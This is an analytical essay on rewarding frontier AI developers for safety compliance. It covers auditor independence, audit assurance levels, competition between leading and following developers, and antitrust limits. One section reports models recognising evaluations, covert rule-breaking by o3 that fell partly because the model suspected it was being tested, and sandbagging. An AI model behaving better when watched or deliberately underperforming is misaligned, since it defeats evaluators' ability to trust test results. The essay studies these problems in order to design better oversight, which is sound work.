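Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required heavily polluting plants to commission regular audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59 per cent. Even if every plant that failed an audit was really over the limit, the audits exposed fewer than one violator in eight, so d in the condition for real compliance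 would have been at most 0.12.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the audit rules for them:

- **Assignment:** The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- **Payment:** The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- **Re-checks:** Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
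- **Bonuses:** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it wasn't. Duflo and colleagues found that the plants these auditors inspected later cut their emissions. Most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

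The experiment changed the rules at the same time, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. It also relied on a regulator that could already fine or close plants, so honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up. Re-checks like these could also reveal when a private AI auditor had missed unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues would have the government withhold the auditor's reward in those cases.

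Repeating the experiment with AI developers would be harder. A second inspector who measures a chimney's smoke with the same instrument should get about the same answer as the first, but two competent teams of AI evaluators could disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An honest auditor could then be punished because of a mistaken re-check.

### What an audit of a frontier developer could check

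*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for frontier developers. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including unreleased models it uses internally.

The paper recommends this breadth because a narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. A company could show auditors its best-controlled product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. It could also loosen the product's settings a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might carry them out when it is part of a larger system with access to other software. A company could also protect its public product well but guard its model weights poorly.

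To make clear how much an audit can establish, Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
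| **2, moderate** | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, decision records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Long-running concealment and undisclosed models |
| **3, high** | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, and any process they ask about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
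| **4, very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and facilities inspected at short notice | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

They recommended Level 1 for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected Level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought Levels 3 and 4 might become practical during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

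Level 1 auditors mostly take the company's word, so d is close to zero for a developer that sets out to deceive them. Level 2 auditors should catch sloppiness and many differences between policy and practice, including much of what Meyer and Rowan described. But they also assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and a $2 billion reward gives it a reason to deceive them. Until Level 3 exists, it would be safer to tie large rewards to facts that a Level 2 auditor can confirm directly, such as whether an evaluator finished testing a model before its release.

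The obstacles to auditing are a lack of access, proven methods and staff, not the price. Even $5 million a year is only 0.25 per cent of a $2 billion benefit. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, and they studied models far more than they studied the developers. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they thought the specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

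Auditors' independence is also difficult to ensure in such a small industry. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before taking up certain roles. Payment could not depend on the findings. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's income. An auditor specialising in frontier AI would have so few possible clients that it could hardly stay below that level. An evaluator that takes no money may still soften its criticism, because it needs the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

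Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay auditors in place of the audited company, but they don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on which works best. They would forbid companies to pay their own auditors only from Level 3 upwards. The results from Gujarat are a good reason to start sooner. Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire their own external auditors by 31 December, much as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment.

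The proposal does include something like Gujarat's re-checks. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would inspect audits, perhaps by having a second team repeat them, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The non-profit's model is the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and would gain from greater demand for audits. That is a reason for some caution about their case for buying audits, but not about their list of what audits miss, since that list could reduce demand.

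### Where developers have fallen short of their policies

Outsiders have already caught developers missing their own commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised governments it would publish one for each significant new model. A report followed about three weeks later, and Google described the March release as experimental. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and released its Grok 4 model in July, before finishing the framework in August.

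A company that publishes a document late may still have run its tests. Outsiders noticed these delays because anyone can see whether a document has been published. OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the promised share of computing power was harder to see from outside, and it mattered more. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often developers neglect steps that leave no public trace.

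### When a model can recognise a test

Even a developer that runs every required test can get a misleading result, because a model may behave differently when it recognises the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to spot tests without anyone intending it, since many tests look artificial.

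*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and co-authors, measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Developers have since released much more capable models, which are probably better at recognizing tests.

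A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety if it changes how the model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

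An auditor who sees only test scores cannot tell how much of a developer's compliance is real. Brundage and colleagues want Level 2 auditors to use their access to a model's internal workings to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. They also want developers to promise not to look at auditors' private tests or train models on them without permission.

### Warning signs and what to do about them

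Each warning sign below has a remedy that the withholding party can write into the scheme before it offers a reward.

| Warning sign | Design choice |
|---|---|
| Every developer qualifies at once, and none has changed anything | Ask for a decision that the standard altered, such as a postponed release, and check the records |
| The developers with the worst records are the keenest to join | Set an entry test, and pay the reward only after a period of good conduct |
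| The standard consists mostly of documents and procedures | Add results, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards |
| The developer chooses and pays its auditor | Assign auditors at random from an accredited pool, pay them from a central fund and repeat some of their work |
| The auditor sees only the best-known product | Let the auditor choose which models to examine, and compare the list of models with records of computing use |
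| The certificate outlasts the model it describes | Make it lapse after a major change until an auditor has reviewed the change |
| The model behaves better in tests than in use | Compare test results with samples of ordinary use, and give auditors access to the model's internal workings |
| Journalists and former staff find problems that auditors missed | Protect and reward whistleblowers, and re-check the auditor's other work |

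Most of these choices raise d, but some could also raise q. The time skilled attackers need to get past the same safeguards can vary from an hour to a week. An auditor picked at random may know less about a particular risk. If a certificate lapsed after every small update, a developer could lose its reward for fixing a fault. In the example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the necessary d from 0.725 to 0.825.

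Developers therefore need a chance to correct factual errors before an auditor reports, and someone independent to settle disputes. The January proposal includes both. The withholding party could also order a second audit before withdrawing a large benefit. At Level 2 that might cost about $1 million, far less than the $2 billion a mistake would cost an honest developer.

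## Which developers the rewards can move

A reward that persuades one developer to comply may not persuade another, even when auditors can tell real compliance from pretence, because developers differ in what they gain from the reward and what they give up to earn it. There is a good argument that rewards work better on marginal developers than on leading ones. Leading developers can supply themselves with much of what others might withhold, they lose more profit from delay, and their suppliers and governments are reluctant to do without them. This argument is fairly strong when a standard requires long delays, but much weaker when it requires testing and security.

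### An example with three developers

Suppose p − q is 0.7 for everyone, so that a developer complies if 0.7 × S is at least C.

| | Value of the benefit (S) | Net cost of complying (C) | Incentive (0.7 × S) | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginal developer** | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.35 billion | Yes |
| **Leading developer** | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2.1 billion | No |
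| **Developer outside every scheme** | $0 | More than $0 | $0 | No |

The leader would lose a benefit worth six times the marginal developer's, but complying would cost it 25 times as much. At these odds, a developer has reason to comply only if the benefit is worth at least 1.43 times the cost, so the leader's benefit would have to be worth $7.1 billion.

The leader might also accept a less demanding standard. Suppose its $5 billion cost consists of $0.5 billion for testing and security and $4.5 billion in profit lost over a 90-day delay, or $50 million a day. The $2.1 billion incentive would then pay for the testing and security and 32 days of delay, so the leader would refuse the 90-day standard but accept one that required only a month's delay.

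### What makes a leader hard to move

Leading developers can raise very large sums. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. A company that can raise this much from the public does not need a loan with safety conditions. It can also lease its own data centres and insure itself, and each of these substitutes reduces S.

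Delay is expensive for a company that is growing fast. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before. If revenue had stayed flat the next quarter instead of growing 45 per cent again, the company would have lost about $7.6 billion. Holding back a single model would probably cost much less, because customers could keep using the existing ones. Mowshowitz attributes part of the third quarter's slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', so falling behind seems to have cost the company some revenue, though its sales still grew by nearly half.

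Some requirements would harm a leading developer far more than a late release would. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, a limit on such research would threaten the whole business, and no contract or discount could make up for that. The limit would do much less harm if it also applied to Anthropic's rivals.

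Suppliers also find it harder to refuse a leader. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. A supplier with that much at stake may overlook a breach. If p fell to 0.4 for the leader in the example while q was 0.1, the incentive would drop from $2.1 billion to $0.9 billion, which would cover the testing and only eight days of delay.

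The same accounts show that leading developers differ in how much they depend on investors. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and relied on investors to cover an operating loss of about $21 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A safety condition on new funding would therefore have influenced OpenAI in 2025 more than it would influence Anthropic now.

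### Where leaders have more to lose

Leading developers depend heavily on business customers, who can leave. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of this came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earned in the following three months. Anthropic's computing costs are mostly fixed years ahead, so losing customers would hurt it quickly.

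At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales to businesses come to about $54 billion a year. It spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on the computing power that served its customers, so losing $8.4 billion of sales would cost it about $7.1 billion of profit, which is the S the leader in the example needs. By this rough estimate, buyers responsible for about a sixth of business sales could induce a leader of Anthropic's size to comply, if they insisted on compliance and could recognise it reliably.

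Reliable recognition is the difficult part. If customers judged developers so poorly that p − q was 0.1, S would have to be $50 billion, and even losing every business customer would not be enough. Buyers would have to rely on a trustworthy certificate instead of their own impressions. Anthropic is also reducing its exposure to losing customers, since it now offers businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts they cannot cancel.

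Public shareholders are another possible source of pressure. Anthropic and SpaceX listed in 2026, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, so it has a reason to describe its safety work accurately. They have much less power to make it do more of that work. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board.

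Dissatisfied shareholders can still sell, but a falling share price does not show why they sold. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's share price rose to almost $115 and then fell to about $95, for reasons unrelated to safety standards. Shareholders may also want the company to release its models sooner. The trust is probably the better hope for safety because its members do not profit from a faster release, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

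A high share price does give a leader its own reason to be careful. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day. For a company of that value, reducing the chance of a ruinous accident by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $5 billion, which equals the leader's net cost in the example. If its executives had left that benefit out of their estimate of C, it would cover the cost of complying without any reward. They might well leave it out, since Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's problems and nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

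Leaders can also spread fixed costs over larger sales. Some parts of a safety programme, such as developing a test for dangerous capabilities or protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service, cost about the same whatever the company earns. Suppose a second standard requires no delay but makes every developer spend $0.4 billion on testing and security. The benefits are the same as before.

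| | Marginal developer (incentive $0.35 billion) | Leading developer (incentive $2.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard with a 90-day delay** | Costs $0.2 billion, so it complies | Costs $5 billion, so it refuses |
| **Standard with a fixed $0.4 billion programme** | Costs $0.4 billion, so it refuses | Costs $0.4 billion, so it complies |

The result reverses because lost profit grows with a company's sales, while the programme's cost does not. Rewards should therefore be better at getting leaders to test and protect their models than at getting them to wait.

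Leaders' recent conduct fits this pattern. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined the Frontier Model Forum, the White House accord and the EU code, none of which requires a long delay. OpenAI also accepted a short delay in the summer of 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model, then released it to the public on 9 July. This conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that only marginal developers respond to pressure, but it doesn't prove that rewards caused the leaders' cooperation, since leaders also attract more scrutiny.

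### When a follower gambles on speed

A marginal developer may also be harder to influence than the first example implies, because a company close to failure has little to lose. Suppose a struggling developer would be worth $5 billion if it survived, and believes that following the standard would cut its chance of survival from 30 to 10 per cent. Complying would cost it $1 billion in expected value, five times the C in that example. A $0.5 billion benefit would cover only half of that.

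The benefit may be worth less than $0.5 billion to such a company. If it is a contract that starts in two years, a developer with a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long would value it today at about $50 million. Threats are weaker for the same reason, since losing a future customer would do little harm to a company that expects to close. Trout lists the struggle to survive among the pressures that distort how much care companies take, and in the race experiment, players who were behind took the unsafe option more often.

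A reward that helps the company survive could change its decision. Computing power or cash that arrived every month and stopped after a breach would give the company something to lose immediately and reduce its need to gamble. Whoever provides the reward would have to accept that the company might fail despite the support.

Other followers are behind in capability but well funded. Amazon's best open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind the leading proprietary models in December 2026, yet Amazon owns one of the largest cloud businesses in the world. Meta is in a similar position. Compute or finance that would transform a start-up would mean little to either company, but both have valuable reputations and many business customers to protect. A scheme that sorted developers by capability alone would treat Amazon as if it needed the same things as a start-up that is also six months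 behind.

### Developers beyond the reach of the rewards

For some developers, S is zero or close to it. One possible reason is that they have no customers. Safe Superintelligence, led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product when Nvidia took a substantial stake in it in July 2026. The company expected the investment to let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Government and business buyers have no purchases to withhold from such a company. It also doesn't lose sales by delaying a release, at least until it has something to release.

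Customers and procurement officers have no influence over a laboratory without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, but investors and chip suppliers have some. The company had raised $7 billion by August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. Nvidia both sells chips and owns part of the company, so it could have made its investment conditional on outside evaluations.

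Developers that publish their models' weights are harder to influence with rewards. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so withdrawing a reward can only affect the developer's next model. Many of the best open-weight models also come from Chinese developers, which have no prospect of getting American government contracts or security clearances.

Even so, Chinese developers have foreign sales to lose. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives the model's weights away but also sells access to it for dollars. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot charged half what Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. If American companies could use only certified models, Moonshot would lose some of those sales, and American cloud companies would have to stop offering the model. Individuals and companies elsewhere could still run it on their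 own computers. An American scheme also could not attach conditions to contracts or computing power, as the Chinese government could.

In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that US policymakers had debated banning open models and decided against it. A ban would have had little effect on people who had already downloaded the weights.

How much these developers matter depends on how far behind they are, and estimates vary with the method:

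| Estimate | How it measures the lag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Raschka** | Days since a public proprietary model first reached the open model's score | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| **Epoch AI** | Average gap on a combined index of capabilities since January 2026 | 4 months |
| **Mozilla** | Length of the software tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| ***How far behind are open models?*** | Results on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

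Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the first row for 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since because no better open model has replaced it. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over the year. The difference between public and private tests in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that some open models do better on questions their developers have been able to practise on, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. All four estimates also leave out models that the leading companies have not released, so the true gap would be longer.

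A lag of a few months is still short enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser. A scheme that made every leading American developer cautious would not have prevented this.

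### If only followers comply

Rewards that move only marginal developers could strengthen the leaders. If a developer three months behind the leader delays its next model by three months, and the leader does not slow down, the gap grows to six months. Customers notice such differences in capability. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, and that many people pay extra for them even though open models have improved. The most capable models would then come from a company that no reward had restrained, and its added sales would make it even harder for rewards to influence.

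Having fewer developers could benefit safety in some ways. By Olson's reasoning, each would bear more of the consequences of its own carelessness and could monitor the others more easily. Interconnects already counts only four substantial providers of closed models. But having fewer developers helps only if those that remain restrain themselves, and a leader that gained its position by ignoring a standard has shown that it prefers not to.

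A badly designed reward can also reduce competition when the leader complies. Under the standard with a fixed $0.4 billion programme, the leader keeps 90 per cent of a $3 billion benefit on average and ends up $2.3 billion better off after paying for the programme. The marginal developer cannot justify the programme's cost, so it breaches the standard and expects to keep only $0.1 billion. The scheme in effect subsidises its larger rival. A new company would face the same fixed cost before it had any sales, and might not enter the market.

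The lighter audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for developers below the top would reduce this effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would still need an audit, because the proposal covers any model no more than a year behind the best. Sharing the fixed costs would also help. If a public fund paid half of the marginal developer's $0.4 billion cost, the developer would pay $0.2 billion and would comply. The fund could get better value by paying once for tests that every small developer could use.

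Lighter duties below a threshold give developers just under it a reason to stay there, or to appear to. The least burdensome parts of a standard, such as reporting serious incidents, could apply to every frontier developer so that crossing the threshold would add fewer duties.

### If only leaders comply

Rewards that influence only the leaders would restrain the most capable models first, where new dangers are likely to appear, but followers could catch up. If every closed developer held back its next model for 90 days and Moonshot kept to its own schedule, a lead of 93 days would almost disappear. If the private tests are right and the lead is eight to ten months, five to seven months would remain. Leaders therefore need to know which measure is right when deciding whether they can wait.

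But the followers might not keep to their schedule. They learn from the leaders' published research and can train their models on leading models' answers, so a pause by the leaders would probably slow the followers too. They have also caught up before without ending the leaders' advantage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out, and the closed developers then moved ahead again.

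As the gap narrows, restraint costs the leader more, because customers have a better and often cheaper alternative. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one widely used index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and was half the price. A reward that covered a leader's costs when its nearest rival was six months behind might not cover them when the rival was three months behind, and a leader that expected this might abandon the standard early. A withholding party would have to review the size of the reward as the market changed, or ask for shorter delays when the lead was small.

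A developer's restraint can be useful even if followers later undo it, because it gives other people time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted organisations for defensive work before most attackers had anything comparable. If open models reach the same level four months later, browser and operating system makers have about four months to find flaws and get fixes to users.

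## Putting the rewards together and keeping them credible

Few of the rewards described so far are large enough to make a leading developer comply, but several together might be. The parties offering them would have to rely on the same evidence, withhold their rewards from the same developer at about the same time, and stay within antitrust law. They would also have to keep withholding the rewards after an election or a change of policy.

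### Why one reward is rarely enough

In the earlier example, following the standard cost a developer a net $1.3 billion. The table lists rewards from the other examples. The compute figure is based on a supplier that acts on only a quarter of breaches.

| Reward | Value (S) | p − q | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | $3 billion | 0.15 | $450 million |
| Savings on researchers' pay | $440 million | 0.7 | $308 million |
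| Federal contracts at list prices | $300 million | 0.7 | $210 million |
| Exemption from state laws | $300 million | 0.7 | $210 million |
| Safe harbour from liability | $250 million | 0.7 | $175 million |
| Insurance discount | $50 million | 0.7 | $35 million |
| **All six** | | | **$1,388 million** |

All six rewards together barely cover the cost, and removing any one except the insurance discount would make the total too low. The total may also be an overestimate, because some of the rewards probably overlap. A less demanding standard would need fewer rewards. If it required only $400 million of testing and security, the contracts, the exemption and the safe harbour would be enough, since they are worth $595 million together.

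The parties that withhold rewards could all use the same audit, because qualified auditors are scarce and a developer that had to satisfy six different standards would spend much of its effort on paperwork. Brundage wants the standards to overlap only partly, so that some of them can set a minimum while others push developers to keep improving.

### One certificate or several levels

The simplest arrangement is a single certificate that brings every reward, but then one mistake by the auditor gives a careless developer all of them. Suppose the certificate is worth $2 billion and auditors wrongly give it to one careless developer in five. Each of those developers keeps the whole $2 billion, and its customers, insurer and suppliers all stop looking for problems because they trust the certificate.

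Now suppose that four parties each control $0.5 billion and check the developer separately, with the same error rate. If their errors were unrelated, a careless developer would keep all four rewards only about once in 600 cases, so at least one party would almost always notice the breach. The developer would still keep $0.4 billion on average, so its incentive to comply would not change. Separate checks also make a careful developer less likely to lose everything. If each check wrongly fails one careful developer in ten, the chance of losing everything falls from 10 per cent with a single certificate to one in 10,000 with four checks, although the chance of losing at least one reward rises to 34 per cent.

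In practice the mistakes would be related, because all four would read many of the same documents. A reasonable compromise is one main audit, with a second team repeating part of it before the developer receives the largest rewards.

Rewards can also rise in steps, so that a developer gets something for meeting part of the standard. In the earlier example, the leading developer had $3 billion of benefits at stake and refused a standard that would have cost it $5 billion. Testing and security made up $0.5 billion of that cost, and a 90-day delay made up the other $4.5 billion. The marginal developer had $500 million at stake and accepted the same standard at a cost of $200 million. Suppose $50 million of that was for testing and security. The table shows what happens if five-sixths of the benefits go to developers that test, secure their models and wait 20 days, and the remaining sixth to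 those that wait the full 90.

| | Leading developer | Marginal developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower level: testing, security and 20 days** | Incentive $1.75 billion, cost $1.5 billion: accepts | Incentive $292 million, cost $83 million: accepts |
| **Upper level: another 70 days** | Incentive $0.35 billion, cost $3.5 billion: refuses | Incentive $58 million, cost $117 million: refuses |

With graded rewards, the leader does something instead of nothing, but the marginal developer waits 20 days instead of 90. Graded rewards are better when the leaders' models are the main danger, and a single demanding certificate is better when most developers would accept it. Some breaches should disqualify a developer from rewards at every level. Hiding a model from the auditor is one, because it makes the rest of the audit worthless.

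### Why each party hopes another will refuse

Suppose five cloud companies serve a careless developer. Refusing to serve it would cost each company $300 million in profit, and each refusal would reduce the danger by an amount worth $100 million to each of the five. A company that refuses alone loses a net $200 million, but if all five refuse, each gains a net $200 million. However, a company does best if it keeps serving the developer while the other four refuse, because it gains $400 million at no cost and may also pick up the business they turned away.

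This is a second-order free-rider problem, which Oliver also noticed. The rewards were meant to stop developers from free-riding on one another's caution, but each party that must withhold the rewards can leave the refusing to others. The problem gets worse as a scheme adds more of these parties, because each can more plausibly tell itself that its own refusal will make no difference.

A few refusals require almost no sacrifice. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The recruits have already made their choice, so explaining it takes little effort. A cloud company or a government agency needs some other reason to act.

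One remedy is to commit in advance. A cloud company could write the condition into its contract before it depends on the developer's payments. But after a breach, both companies may prefer to waive the condition, so the contract should let a third party, such as a lender or a public body, enforce it.

An automatic trigger makes losing the reward the default. If a developer's access to new capacity ends unless it renews its certificate, a supplier has to take a visible step to keep serving it after the certificate lapses. The nuclear insurer NEIL's rule on lost INPO membership worked this way.

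The default can also work against safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

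A law that requires every supplier to refuse is the most complete remedy, because no supplier can then gain business by continuing to supply while others refuse. Without such a law, a levy on the industry could compensate those that refuse. In the example, a payment of just over $200 million would make refusing worthwhile for each cloud company even if it acted alone.

Under any of these remedies, an independent body should decide whether a breach has happened. A supplier that had to make the accusation itself would risk a lawsuit as well as the lost sale.

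### What antitrust law allows

A company can generally decide on its own whom to serve, but agreements between competitors are legally riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without hearing the justification.

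Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreed pause could fall into the second group because it resembles an agreement among competitors to limit output. Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

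Cloud companies that agreed to serve only developers with a safety certificate would invite the same kind of antitrust claim as in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), especially if they sold competing models. In that case, a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply gas to burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed.

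This limits the remedies for free-riding among suppliers. Each would be more willing to refuse if the others promised to do the same, but exchanging those promises would turn their separate decisions into an agreement. Felstead similarly argues that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause arrangement effective also prove that it exists.

Felstead thinks it is safer for each developer to contract separately with a shared auditor, but still sees a problem if one company's failed test obliges the others to pause. A reward scheme can avoid this problem by making a failed audit affect only the developer that failed it. Each supplier would also have to adopt its own condition without waiting for its competitors to agree.

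On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their main evidence was that the other companies' leaders had publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, which seems weak evidence of a binding deal. The plaintiffs did not object to companies slowing down individually or asking for regulation, so a reward scheme in which every developer decides for itself would be easier to defend against their complaint.

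Developers have more freedom to test models together and write standards. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats, and some AI safety research might qualify.

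Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies more than the law itself does. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity in the new guidelines.

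The most detailed proposed exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed in July. It has two parts:

- Companies could share information and assistance about specified dangers, including stolen models, help with weapons, and loss of human control. This part does not permit boycotts.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction.

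In court, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The attorney general could stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger. The ban on boycotts applies only to the first part, so suppliers might argue that the second lets them jointly refuse compute for a dangerous training run. A cloud company with its own competing model would find it hard to prove that it had refused almost entirely for security reasons. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors from both parties for a House version, but Congress has not passed either bill.

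Antitrust exemptions have powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one for companies this large. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gave some historical support for this suspicion, noting that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppressed competition.

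Most of those experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested a standard-setting organisation, which could work under existing law. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan. Such a letter would suit a certification scheme because the department could examine the scheme's entry rules and appeals procedure. It would not prevent private lawsuits or bind a state's attorney general.

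If Congress required suppliers to turn away uncertified developers, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the suppliers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other. The law would also solve the second-order free-rider problem.

### What survives a change of government

American policy on AI changed direction several times in 2026. In May President Trump dropped a planned executive order after technology billionaires lobbied against it (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Trump rejected calls for regulation in mid-September and signed the White House accord two weeks later. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass AI legislation, though the White House may resist it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for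 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the likely change.

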